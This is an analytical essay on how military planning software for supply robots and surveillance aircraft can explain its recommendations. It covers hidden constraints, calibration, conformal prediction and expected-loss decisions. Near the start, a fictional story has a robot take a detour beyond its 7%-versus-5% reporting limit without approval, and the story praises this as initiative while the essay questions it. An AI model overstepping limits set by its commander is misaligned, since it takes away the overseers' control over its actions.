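Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagine a system that offers a choice of plans instead of a single recommendation. In their fictional story, a wounded soldier needs surgery, enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, and a ground robot has to make the journey. It offers the commander three routes:

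| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, over open ground | Fastest | Highest risk of detection |
| Off-road, partly under trees | Moderate risk of detection | Debris may block the way |
| Steep and well concealed | Lowest risk of detection | Slow, and may exhaust the robot's energy |

For each route, the commander sees the completion time, the chances of detection and mechanical failure, the energy needed and an estimate of the mission's complexity. After checking how speed would affect detection, the commander picks the route under the trees. The orders are to put concealment ahead of speed, to report if exposure rises above normal limits, and to notify the commander, with a recommendation, of any deviation that adds more than 5% to the travel time.

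A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7%. The robot's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour on its own, and the commander approves when the news arrives. In the story this counts as good initiative. It also means the 5% limit was not a hard constraint, since the robot could weigh it against the patient's life. A commander choosing between routes should know in advance which limits the software may relax, but the list of routes did not include this.

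The story is an illustration, so it is not evidence that commanders choose better when offered three routes. Compared with a single recommendation, three routes let the commander weigh speed against concealment after seeing how much of one must be given up for the other. Comparing them takes time, and the software still decides which three to offer.

### Why Robot A?

In the supply run, the system's cost function has only one term, the mean travel time. When the operator asks "why not Robot B?", the planner imposes that choice and finds the ridge track. A full comparison would look like this:

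| | Robot A, valley road | Robot B, ridge track | Difference (B − A) | Used in the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time | 32 minutes | 35 minutes | +3 minutes | Yes |
| Chance of breakdown | 2% | 6% | +4 percentage points | No |
| Standard deviation of travel time | 6 minutes | 2.5 minutes | −3.5 minutes | No |
| 40-minute limit | – | – | – | No |

An accurate explanation would therefore be: "The system chose Robot A only because it is 3 minutes faster on average. Robot A is also less likely to break down, but the ranking did not use the chance of breakdown or the 40-minute limit." Listing the lower chance of breakdown as a reason would misreport the calculation, even though the figure is correct.

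Without the last column, the screen would show only travel time and chance of breakdown, and Robot A is best on both. Sukkerd and colleagues' method would find no trade-off to explain, because no available plan improves on A in either. Changing the weights would not change the choice either, since any positive weights on those two criteria favour A.

Robot B's only advantage is its less variable travel time, which matters only because the medical post has a deadline. Requiring the average travel time to meet that deadline would not change the choice, because both averages, 32 and 35, are below 40. The planner would have to score each robot's chance of arriving on time, and B could score higher on that measure.

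Test staff can check for a missing limit without reading the code. They enter an impossible deadline, say five minutes, and ask for a new plan. If the system still recommends Robot A at the same cost and gives no warning, the deadline does not affect its choice.

### Rules the operator cannot see

In the supply run, a missing limit makes a doubtful plan look good. Hidden rules can also remove a good plan from view. In the Australian scenario, for example, the policy checker COMPACT blocks a surveillance aircraft's direct route without explanation.

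The contrastive explanations described so far fail in that situation. Jose and colleagues assume that the planner considered the user's alternative, but the planner did not consider the direct route because it breaks a hard constraint. If the software gives the direct route an infinite cost, the difference in cost from the recommended route is also infinite, which doesn't help an operator. If the software instead returns the nearest permitted route, that route is slow, and the operator may conclude that no faster one exists.

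The operator in the scenario had a good case for an exception, but wanted to override the block only if civilian airspace was the only reason for it. COMPACT also keeps routes apart, so the block might have been preventing a collision with another aircraft. With an override button but no explanation, the operator could not have known whether overriding the block would save the mission or cause an accident.

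*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that suits this problem. The software looks for conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can satisfy together, although dropping any one goal would make the rest achievable. It also looks for corrections, which are the smallest sets of goals the user could give up to make all the others achievable.

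Let T stand for arriving in time and C for staying out of civilian airspace. If C is the only obstacle, the conflict is {T, C}, and the operator can give up either one. Now suppose the direct route also breaks a rule, S, about separation from other aircraft. There are then two conflicts, {T, C} and {T, S}. The possible corrections are to give up T alone or both C and S, so waiving the airspace rule alone would not be enough. The operator could have learned this in seconds, and would also have seen from the answer that approving the slow route meant giving up on arriving in time.

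Larger problems produce too many conflicts to show. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon with 19 competing goals, which generated 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. One group chose from a fixed set of questions and received template answers. The other could type questions or pick suggested ones, and a language model translated between the user and the planning software. People found the language model more helpful, but their plans scored about the same, averaging 20.8 against 20.5 out of a possible 27. The model (GPT-4.1-mini, now well behind current ones) correctly interpreted 91 of the 100 questions checked. An operator facing one blocked route could probably use a button marked "Why is this blocked?" rather than a conversation.

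A military version would also need to state who, if anyone, may set aside each rule in the answer, because an operator cannot waive the laws of war to save ten minutes the way the family could drop any goal it liked. Gaetjens and colleagues leave open whether operators or command should have the power to set rules aside.

They also describe a case in which the planner lacks a rule it needs. Two invented countries are running a joint mission, and one lends the other a drone, which must still obey its owner's rules of engagement. The mission then crosses a border that those rules forbid the drone to cross. Nobody considered this when the system allocated the drone, and it is now too late to send another. Comparing drones on speed and fuel would not have revealed the problem, because the rule was missing from the calculation for all of them. A list of the rules the software had checked, and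 which country each came from, would have given the operator a chance to notice the gap before the drone took off.

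## Explaining how far an estimate can be relied on

The explanation "Robot A is 3 minutes faster on average" is accurate, but the operator cannot work out from it how likely either robot is to reach the medical post within 40 minutes. For that, the operator needs the spread of travel times as well as the mean. To judge how far to trust both numbers, the operator also needs to know how many runs they come from, how often similar estimates have been wrong, and in what conditions the robots made those runs.

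### The chance of arriving within 40 minutes

If travel times follow a normal distribution, the calculation starts by expressing the time limit as a number of standard deviations above the mean:

z = (limit − mean) / standard deviation

For Robot A this is (40 − 32)/6 = 1.33, and for Robot B it is (40 − 35)/2.5 = 2. A standard table gives the share of runs below each point. Multiplying that share by the chance that the robot does not break down gives the chance of an on-time delivery. For Robot A, that is 0.909 × 0.98 = 0.891.

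| | Robot A, valley road | Robot B, ridge track |
|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time | 32 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Chance of arriving within 40 minutes if it does not break down | 0.909 | 0.977 |
| Chance of arriving within 40 minutes, with breakdowns | 0.891 | 0.919 |

So the faster robot is less likely to be on time. Over 1,000 such deliveries, Robot A would fail about 109 times and Robot B about 81 times.

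With these figures, Robot B has the better chance only if the time limit is between about 38 and 42 minutes. With a shorter limit, Robot B is too slow on average, and with a longer one, both robots are nearly always fast enough, so Robot B's higher chance of breakdown matters more. An explanation that calls Robot B "more reliable" without mentioning the 40-minute limit would mislead an operator on the next mission.

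### The range for one journey

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability. For a normal distribution, the 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. Robot A's interval runs from about 22 to 42 minutes and Robot B's from about 31 to 39, so only Robot A's extends past the limit.

A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval for the mean, which is much narrower. If Robot A's average comes from 36 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 30 to 34 minutes, while the 95% prediction interval for the next run is about 20 to 44. An operator who took "32 ± 2 minutes" as the range for today's journey would think Robot A was very unlikely to be late. The screen has to label which interval it shows, and the prediction interval is the relevant one for approving a single run.

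### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that would remain even if the system had a perfect model of the process. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the process, and it should shrink with more data, according to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together.

Off-road driving involves uncertainty from both chance and ignorance. *EVORA* (2023), which presents a planner for rough terrain, gives the example of two patches of ground that look the same to the robot but have different grip. Because the robot's camera can't distinguish them, which grip the robot meets is a matter of chance. When the ground is unlike anything in the training data, the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

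The effect of a short record is visible in the formula for a prediction interval when the mean m and standard deviation s come from n past runs:

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the root represents the variation from run to run, and the 1/n represents uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier t, from a standard table, is larger for small samples because they also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With 100 runs, Robot A's 90% interval is about 22 to 42 minutes. With five runs and the same mean and standard deviation, it is about 18 to 46 minutes. More runs would remove the extra width, but even a very large number would not make the interval much narrower than 22 to 42 minutes.

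This can change which robot looks better. If Robot A's figures come from 100 runs and Robot B's from five, the same reasoning lowers Robot B's chance of arriving in time from 97.7% to about 93%. Allowing for breakdowns as well lowers it to about 87%, slightly below Robot A's 89%.

Robot B is more likely to deliver on time only if its chance of breakdown is below about 8.9%. If the 6% estimate comes from six breakdowns in 100 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is roughly 3% to 12%, so those runs are too few to show which robot is more likely to deliver on time. The table omits this interval, which makes the difference between 0.891 and 0.919 look more precise than it is.

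Critics doubt that uncertainty divides cleanly into chance and ignorance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's exact motion, which makes the result partly predictable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words for too many different things. The distinction is still useful to an operator if the explanation names the cause. "Few runs on this track" and "no runs in rain" describe gaps that more runs could fill. If travel times vary because of mud that the robot cannot detect, more runs will not help, but a moisture sensor might.

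### Where a travel-time estimate comes from

An estimate's reliability depends heavily on the conditions. For example, *Predicting Energy Consumption and Traversal Time of Ground Robots for Outdoor Navigation* (Eder and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2023) describes a neural network trained to predict a robot's speed and power use from aerial photographs, elevation and terrain type. The data came from driving a robot at its top speed of one metre per second over grass, mud, and paved and unpaved roads. The predictions were within 11% of the measured values.

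An 11% error on a 32-minute journey is 3.5 minutes, more than the difference between Robots A and B. The record comes from a single site of about 600 by 300 metres, and only 9% of its 10,886 one-metre samples were mud. The researchers excluded acceleration, turning on the spot, and cases in which the robot got stuck, so a delivery system that used such estimates would need a separate figure for how often robots fail to arrive.

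The method predicts the time for each metre of the route and adds the results. Adding cancels most of the independent errors, but not errors that all the predictions share. A 32-minute journey at that speed has about 1,900 one-metre segments. If each prediction were typically off by 20%, independently of the rest, the total would be off by about half a percent. If all the predictions were 20% too low because the ground was wetter than in the training data, the total would also be 20% too low, and a journey estimated at 32 minutes would take 40.

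### Checking the stated chances against the record

Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated system gives a robot a 90% chance of arriving on time in each of 100 runs, the robot should arrive on time in about 90 of them. If the stated chance is 60%, it should do so in about 60.

To check this, test staff sort past runs by the chance the system stated beforehand and count how many arrived on time. Suppose the delivery software has this record:

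| Stated chance | Runs | On time | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 44% to 71% |
| About 70% | 80 | 54 | 68% | 57% to 77% |
| About 80% | 120 | 91 | 76% | 67% to 83% |
| About 90% | 200 | 164 | 82% | 76% to 87% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated chance along the bottom and the observed share up the side. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. All four points here fall below the diagonal, but the first three are close enough that luck could explain the gap. In the last row, 90% lies outside the interval, so the system is overconfident about the runs it rates most highly, which are also the ones an operator is most likely to approve without further checks.

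The interval would be too narrow if most of the 36 late arrivals happened on one wet day, because the runs would not be independent.

Both robots' estimated chances, 0.891 and 0.919, fall in the last row. The record is a reason to expect about 82% rather than 90% from either robot, but it does not help in choosing between them.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If it gave every run an 82% chance and 82% arrived on time, it would never distinguish a good route from a bad one. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes both qualities into account. For N runs, it is

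(1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated chance for run i, and oᵢ is 1 if the robot arrived on time and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the 200 runs with a stated chance of 90%, each arrival on time contributes 0.01 and each late one 0.81, so the score is 0.154. Stating 82% every time would have scored 0.148. Suppose 100 of these runs were on valley roads, where 75 arrived on time, and 100 were on ridge tracks, where 89 did. Stating 75% for the valley roads and 89% for the ridge tracks would have scored 0.143. The last two sets of forecasts are equally well calibrated, but only the one that separates the routes would help an operator choose between them.

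Brier scores also depend on how predictable the runs are. A supplier who tests on easy roads will get a better score than one who tests in a bog, so a buyer should compare two systems on the same runs.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

The on-time chances for Robots A and B are based on a bell curve, but real journey times often have a longer tail on one side, since a robot can easily be 30 minutes late but not 30 minutes early. Conformal prediction replaces the assumed curve with a ranking of past errors. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

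Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe. Applied to travel times, it works like this:

1. Take past runs that played no part in building the model, say 99 of them. For each one, subtract the predicted time from the actual time, so that a positive error means the robot was slower than predicted.
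2. Rank the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% bound, find the error at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounding up if the result is not a whole number.
4. Add that error to the new prediction.

If the 90th smallest error is 9 minutes, Robot A's upper bound is 32 + 9 = 41 minutes.

This works because, if today's run is like the 99 past runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest past error. The argument holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model makes large errors, so the bound is high.

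The bell curve would give Robot A a 90% upper bound of 39.7 minutes, which is within the medical post's 40-minute limit, while the conformal bound of 41 minutes exceeds it. Robot A could still arrive on time, but the past errors do not support a 90% guarantee that it will.

Adding the same 9 minutes to every prediction would give Robot B a bound of 44 minutes, which is too high because its times vary much less than Robot A's. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to correct this by dividing each past error by the spread the system predicted for that run, ranking the scaled errors, and multiplying the chosen one by the new run's predicted spread. If the 90th smallest scaled error is 1.5, Robot A's bound is still 32 + 1.5 × 6 = 41 minutes, but Robot B's is 35 + 1.5 × 2.5 = 38.75 minutes.

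If the 99 runs include only robots that arrived, the bound doesn't account for breakdowns. In that case, Robot A's 2% chance of breaking down lowers its guaranteed chance of arriving within 41 minutes from 90% to about 88%.

The size of the record also matters. With fewer than nine past errors, the method cannot give a finite 90% bound. With 99, the 90% is an average over the records that the test staff might have collected. For any one record of that size, the true share of new errors within the bound follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, and about nine times in ten it lies between roughly 85% and 94%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 runs, which usually keeps the share between 88% and 92%, but few armies will have that many comparable supply runs for one type of robot.

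### When conditions change or an enemy reacts

The ranking argument requires the past runs and today's run to be exchangeable, which means shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Rain, a heavier load or new driving software can violate this condition.

A small change from the recorded runs can weaken the coverage guarantee considerably. Suppose that no event's probability today differs from its probability in those runs by more than 5 percentage points. A theorem that Angelopoulos and Bates present then guarantees only about 80% coverage instead of 90% (0.9 − 2 × 0.99 × 0.05). This is a worst case and the real loss may be smaller, but the operator cannot tell that from the record.

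If the test staff know what has changed, they can give more weight to the past runs that most resemble today's. After rain, for example, this works only if the record includes some runs on wet ground and wet ground still affects the robot as it did in those runs.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, simulated a vehicle avoiding two others in a corridor, using ten environments progressively further from the calibration conditions. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, the ordinary conformal method led to frequent safety violations. Versions that added an extra margin met the 90% target in all ten environments, with almost no collisions. But choosing the margin requires an estimate of how far conditions have moved, which they say is impossible without any prior knowledge. They estimated it from data gathered in the new conditions or in similar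 ones, and an operator sending the first robot up a newly shelled road may have neither kind of data.

An enemy creates a harder problem, because conditions may change in response to the plan. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. If the car speeds up, the pedestrian may decide not to cross, so errors recorded with a slow car no longer represent what will happen. The method starts with a cautiously wide margin and changes the car's plan in stages. At each stage it recalculates the margin from new observations, which can narrow it, and adds an allowance for how the pedestrian might react to the next change. The allowance relies on the assumption that a small change in the plan causes at most a proportionate change in the pedestrian's movements.

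That is reasonable for a pedestrian but not for an enemy watching the valley road, who can do nothing for 99 runs and lay a mine before the hundredth. The good record might even lead to the attack, since software that always picks the route with the lowest mean time will keep sending robots down the same road. Ranking past errors cannot rule this out, so the operator needs current intelligence about the road.

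Guarantees can also fail when no enemy is involved. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), updating the safety margins in a group of robots may invalidate the guarantee, because the new margins change how the robots behave.

### How people read the numbers

Even a well-founded estimate doesn't help an operator who misreads it. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) propose that an operator's screen should show what the system intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in that forecast. They apply this to the IMPACT control station. They suggest that when time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. They also expect more information to make people trust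 an unreliable system less.

Designers then have to choose between words and numbers to express an estimate's probability. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared the two in an experiment with 1,202 people. It used a scheme like those intelligence organisations use, in which each phrase stands for a range of percentages. Numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probabilities better than words alone on all three measures of agreement, and made it easier to tell low probabilities from high ones.

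Verbal labels can obscure how close or far apart two estimates are. In NATO's intelligence doctrine, "likely" covers 60% to 90%. In the supply run, Robot A's 89% would therefore get the same label as a 61% chance, while Robot B's 92% would fall into a higher category.

But a number can be ambiguous too. Verdiesen and Dignum (2023), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, asked two panels of experts to rank ways of using an armed drone to protect soldiers clearing a road of explosives. In some options, the drone recognised weapons pointing at the soldiers, while in others it used facial recognition to identify three people behind a rock as members of an opposing group, "with a confidence of 99%". The military participants thought the 99% made the system more reliable, but a computer-vision expert thought that figure was too uncertain and made the system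 harder to understand.

This disagreement is striking, but the evidence is limited. Fourteen people took part, 12 gave usable results, and only about three (21%) were military personnel. The options with the 99% figure also used facial recognition, unlike the others, so the study did not isolate the effect of the number.

Either reading could be right, because the scenario did not specify what the 99% measured. Suppose it means that the software recognises 99% of the group's members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If it scans 10,000 people, ten of whom are members, it will correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about 100, so only about 9% of the people it flags will be members. If the 99% instead means that 99 out of every 100 people flagged in similar conditions turned out to be members, the soldiers' reading is much more reasonable. The screen should therefore give the figure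 as a count of cases, such as "of 200 people flagged at this level, 198 were members", and state where the count comes from.

### Confidence in one particular run

The operator is approving one journey, but every statistic describes a group of them. The difficulty is that today's journey belongs to many groups. Suppose it is raining, the system recommends the valley road, and it gives Robot A about a 90% chance of arriving on time. The 200 past runs with that stated chance include these:

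| Past runs given about a 90% chance | On time | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 164 of 200 | 82% | 76% to 87% |
| Valley roads | 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| Valley roads in rain | 6 of 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |

The last row is the closest match to today's run, but it includes too few runs to show more than a likely problem. The first row gives a precise estimate, but for a broader set of runs. Better mathematics will not remove this trade-off. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, in the most general case, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual set of conditions. If nine runs in ten were dry, a 90% bound could hold on every dry run and fail on every wet one. Test staff can calculate a separate bound for wet runs, but only if they have enough of them.

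An operator can trust a single estimate based on the overall success rate when the narrower groups have similar rates and the operator knows of nothing that makes today different. In the table, the rates fall as the groups come closer to today's conditions, so the operator should not rely on the 82%, let alone the 90%. Specific knowledge can also outweigh the whole record. If a patrol has just reported a fallen tree across the valley road, the share of past runs that arrived on time is almost irrelevant.

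An essay on military ethics, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, objects to critics who treat reliability as a simple measure that anyone can derive in a straightforward way. The objection applies equally to suppliers who advertise a single success rate. A rate needs its conditions attached, and they have to fit on a screen that the operator can read in seconds. Gaetjens and colleagues call for research on what information people need to make good judgements and how to convey it that quickly. For the supply run, the message might be:

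> Robot A has an estimated 89% chance of delivering by the valley road within 40 minutes, allowing for breakdowns. Of 200 past runs with estimates near 90%, 164 were on time. On valley roads, 75 of 100 were on time, and on valley roads in rain, 6 of 12 were. It is raining now.

The Brier score and the reliability diagram can stay in the test report, where the buyer needs them and the operator does not.

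## Deciding whether to accept, reject or ask for more

An operator who sees that Robot A has an 89% chance of delivering on time can approve the run, refuse it, or ask for more information while the robot waits. Refusing makes sense only if an alternative is better, such as sending Robot B, finding a truck and a driver, or telling the medical post that nothing is coming.

### Questions to ask, in order

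| Question | Part of the explanation that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did anyone test the system for a mission like this? | The software version and the conditions of its tests |
| Does its objective match the commander's? | The values used in the ranking, and any mission limits it ignored |
| Are its estimates calibrated for these conditions? | The record of similar past runs |
| Does the operator know something the system does not? | The inputs, with their sources and dates |
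| Is a better option available in time? | The next-best option, its chance of success, and any rule that blocked an option |

The order of the questions matters because a "no" to an early one weakens the answers to later ones. If nobody tested the software on snow, its record on dry roads is a poor guide to how well calibrated it is on a snowy day. An operator who checks the estimates first could spend a minute on a travel time that the system then uses for the wrong purpose.

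After a "no", the operator should usually correct what is wrong and compare the options again rather than reject the recommendation immediately. Software with the wrong objective can still pick the best robot, and an old map may be accurate for this road. If the mission is outside the tested scope, however, there may be no record to base a correction on, so the operator should plan as if the system had made no recommendation.

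### Scope

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed the AI decision support that companies were offering to armed forces. They suggest that commanders ask about a system's scope, its data, and how people interact with it. They prefer narrow tools, such as one that works out which areas a sniper can see from a given point, because these are easier to test and harder to misuse. They worry more about an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and sends commands to vehicles, because operators are likely to use it for tasks that nobody has validated.

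Even a narrow tool can fail when conditions change. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston might not work in Germany. Operators cannot always see performance getting worse, so the screen should list the conditions in which the tool was tested.

Those conditions should include the people using the system. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), current tests of AI for targeting reveal little about how systems behave in hierarchical, high-pressure, time-limited settings, or how people use them under stress. For example, a delivery robot could pass every road test even though the operators who approve its routes have only practised without a deadline.

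The operator should not have to judge a test programme during a mission. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set criteria for using a system, based on context and risk, and adjust or end its use as conditions change. They compare this to how commanders already adjust rules of engagement. For the delivery software, a rule might be "no use on snow or with loads above 200 kilograms", so the operator would only have to check whether there is snow on the route and how much the load weighs.

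### The commander's objective

In the supply run, the objectives do not match because the software's ranking ignores the 40-minute limit. The operator can use the software's figures but rank the robots by their chance of delivering on time, which puts Robot B ahead.

Gaetjens and colleagues advise developers not to assume that the fastest or most accurate algorithm helps a decision-maker most. They think a less efficient one may sometimes be better if it more closely matches how people ought to decide. Here, a planner that ranked routes by their chance of meeting the limit would need more data than one that compared averages, but the operator would have one less thing to correct.

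The operator also needs to know how strict the limit is. If supplies that arrive after 41 minutes are nearly as useful as supplies that arrive after 39, being a minute late does little harm and the average time matters more. The operator can't learn this from a display, so they should ask the commander before the mission starts.

### When an assessment comes with no rating

To check calibration, the operator needs a stated probability and a record of outcomes to compare it with. In the Australian building-search scenario, command had neither when it ordered tear gas because the robot had found toys.

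The soldiers nearby had other evidence and suspected that the occupants were fighters. They had glimpsed adult-sized people moving, and there had been earlier reports of gunfire from the building. A car with child seats stood outside, but it looked old and untouched, and someone might have planted it. The soldiers admitted some doubt. Command seems to have taken the software's output as confident because it displayed no doubt, and had little experience with such systems.

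A few invented numbers show what a rating would have added. Suppose that, before the search, children and fighters were equally likely. Suppose also that searchers find toys in 80% of buildings sheltering children and in 40% of buildings held by fighters, who often occupy family homes. The toys then raise the chance of children to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

If the gunfire and the adult-sized figures are together three times as likely with fighters inside, the odds on children fall from 2 to 1 to 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance. (This multiplication assumes that the soldiers' evidence is independent of the toys once we know who is inside.)

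At 40%, tear gas could still have been the right choice, since a lethal attack might well have killed children. But command would have had good reason to prepare the soldiers for armed people coming out. It could also have asked for another look. The building was quiet and the scenario gives no deadline, so waiting might have done little harm. When a system gives no rating, the operator should treat its reliability as unknown and ask what the assessment is based on.

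Ratings can also mislead, depending on their wording. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed within a set number of weeks in 90% of the cases where certain indicators appeared. They prefer the second version, which names the indicators, so the reader can check whether they are present now and ask how many cases there were.

There may be very few observations of rare events. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of records of uprisings, far fewer than of weather events. Enemies also hide their most valuable equipment. When observations are this scarce, Probasco and colleagues consider AI less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case.

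Data can also be skewed. Units with poor communications may not report their position or status accurately, while a single busy sensor can flood the system with data about one area. Similarly, if the delivery software leaves out runs in which robots lose radio contact, its records will make the robots look better than they are.

### What the operator knows

Probasco and colleagues argue that people must still exercise judgement in battlefield decisions because more data cannot remove all uncertainty. That is reasonable for questions such as where an enemy will move, but chance alone does not show that human judgement is needed, because people cannot predict a coin flip either. Human judgement helps when the person has information that the system lacks.

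The list of inputs shows whether the planner already has the information the operator knows. Suppose the operator remembers that the valley road is steep near the bridge. If the planner's elevation map includes the slope, marking Robot A down for it would count the slope twice. But if a patrol reported a fallen tree ten minutes ago and the planner's latest road report is from yesterday, the operator should enter the tree and ask for a new plan, or estimate the extra time if the software can't accept the report.

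A second source is only useful if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Another route planner using yesterday's map would also miss the tree. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a US bill that would apply this idea to targeting. For its first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The bill exempts missile defence, where there may be only seconds to respond. It would not cover an unarmed delivery robot, but calling the patrol would provide the same kind of check.

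Operators also have to be willing to use what they know. Untrained users can assume the system is right even when they disagree with it, which Probasco and colleagues call automation bias.

### The rule for choosing B over A

Once the figures are as good as they are going to get, the operator can compare the robots by expected loss. If p is a robot's chance of success, c the cost of sending it and L the loss if the delivery fails, the expected loss is

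c + (1 − p)L

Robot B is the better choice when its expected loss is lower than Robot A's. Rearranging gives the rule:

(p_B − p_A) × L > c_B − c_A

In words, choose B when the gain in the chance of success, multiplied by the loss from failure, exceeds B's extra cost.

On the stated estimates, sending Robot B instead of Robot A raises the chance of success by 0.919 − 0.891 = 0.028. B is therefore worth sending only if a failure would be more than about 36 times as bad as the extra work B requires (1 ÷ 0.028). Suppose that B needs an extra hour of a mechanic's time because the ridge track is hard on its wheels. If the load is blood for a wounded soldier, a failure is worse than 36 hours of repairs, and the operator should send B. If it is tomorrow's rations, A is probably good enough.

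Suppose the operator checks Robot A's record on this road. The robot arrived within the time limit in 82% of the runs it completed, not the 91% estimated from the bell curve. After allowing for breakdowns, its chance of success is 0.82 × 0.98 = 0.804. If B's estimates are sound, choosing B raises the chance of success by 0.115, and the loss from failure need only be about 9 times the extra cost to justify that choice.

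Checking Robot B is essential because if it also arrived on time in only 82% of its completed runs, its chance of success would be 0.82 × 0.94 = 0.771, and A would be better on both cost and success. An operator who checks only the recommended robot will tend to find faults in it and switch to one whose faults are unknown.

For a single decision, the operator needs only the best estimate of p, because expected loss changes in direct proportion to p. The rule therefore leaves out the width of the interval. The width matters when the operator is deciding whether to look for more information, because a wide interval means that p could turn out to be very different from the estimate.

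Doing nothing is also an option, and sending a robot is worthwhile only if p × L exceeds the cost of sending it. In the Australian airspace scenario, the operator approved the slow route because it was the only way to get an aircraft moving. If a late arrival was worthless, it may have been better to keep the aircraft free for another task.

### What reading costs

The 40 minutes for the supply run start when the recommendation appears, so every minute the operator spends on the explanation leaves one less for the journey. After two minutes of reading, Robot A has 38 minutes for a journey that averages 32. The time available is then one standard deviation above the mean instead of 1.33.

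| Chance of success on the stated estimates | Sent at once | Sent after 30 seconds | Sent after two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.891 | 0.876 | 0.825 |
| Robot B | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.832 |

A two-minute delay reduces Robot B's chance of success more than Robot A's, because B's journeys cluster around 35 minutes and its main advantage was that nearly all of them fit within the limit. B's lead in probability of success shrinks to 0.007, so the loss from failure would have to be about 137 times the extra cost of sending B to justify choosing it. If the delay is longer than about 2.2 minutes, A is more likely to succeed.

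Sending B at once gives the best chance of success, 0.919. Sending A at once gives 0.891 if its stated figure is right and 0.804 if the corrected figure is. Reading for two minutes before sending B gives 0.832, which is better than sending A at once only if A's stated figure was too high. If the screen shows the chance of on-time delivery from the start, an operator who doesn't mind B's extra cost doesn't need to spend two minutes reading.

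### When to ask for more

A question can improve the decision only if some answer would change it. If failure costs more than 36 times B's extra cost, the operator should send B on the stated figures, and finding that A is worse than stated would not change that. If failure costs less than about 9 times the extra cost, A is the better choice even if its figure is only 0.804. Checking A's figure is useful only between those ratios.

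Waiting has a price even then. Asking is worth the delay when

q × S > D

where q is the chance that the answer changes the choice, S is the expected loss that the change would save, and D is the expected loss that waiting adds.

Suppose failure costs 20 times B's extra cost, B's estimates are sound, and the answer will reveal whether A's true chance is 0.891 or 0.804. Counting B's extra cost as 1, the expected losses are:

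| Action | If A's stated figure is right | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Send A at once | 2.19 | 3.93 |
| Send B at once | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Ask for 30 seconds, then choose | 2.47 | 2.88 |
| Ask for two minutes, then choose | 3.51 | 4.36 |

In both columns, asking for two minutes is worse than sending B at once, so it is never the right choice here. Asking for 30 seconds is best only if the operator thinks the chance that A's figure is too high is between 21% and 39%. The operator should send A at once if the chance is below that range and B at once if it is above. Even within the range, asking lowers the expected loss by at most about 2%.

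Such a small benefit is a good reason to put the important figures on the screen from the start. But the benefit is small because the deadline is short and there is a good alternative. If the medical post could wait 60 minutes, two minutes of reading would make almost no difference to either robot's chance of success. In the building search, there was no stated hurry, and another look might have prevented casualties.

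Probasco and colleagues cite the 40/70 rule, a military rule of thumb associated with General Colin Powell. Under this rule, a commander needs at least 40% of the information to decide, and a decision made with more than 70% will probably come too late. The warning about delay is sound, but nobody can measure what share of the information they have, so in the supply run the time left and the spread of journey times are much easier to use.

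### Time for human checks

The supply run leaves room for a 30-second check, but some military software may not. In *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Chatham House reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in that war, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Cooper also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Even if both statements are true, a person who has only seconds cannot work through the questions above.

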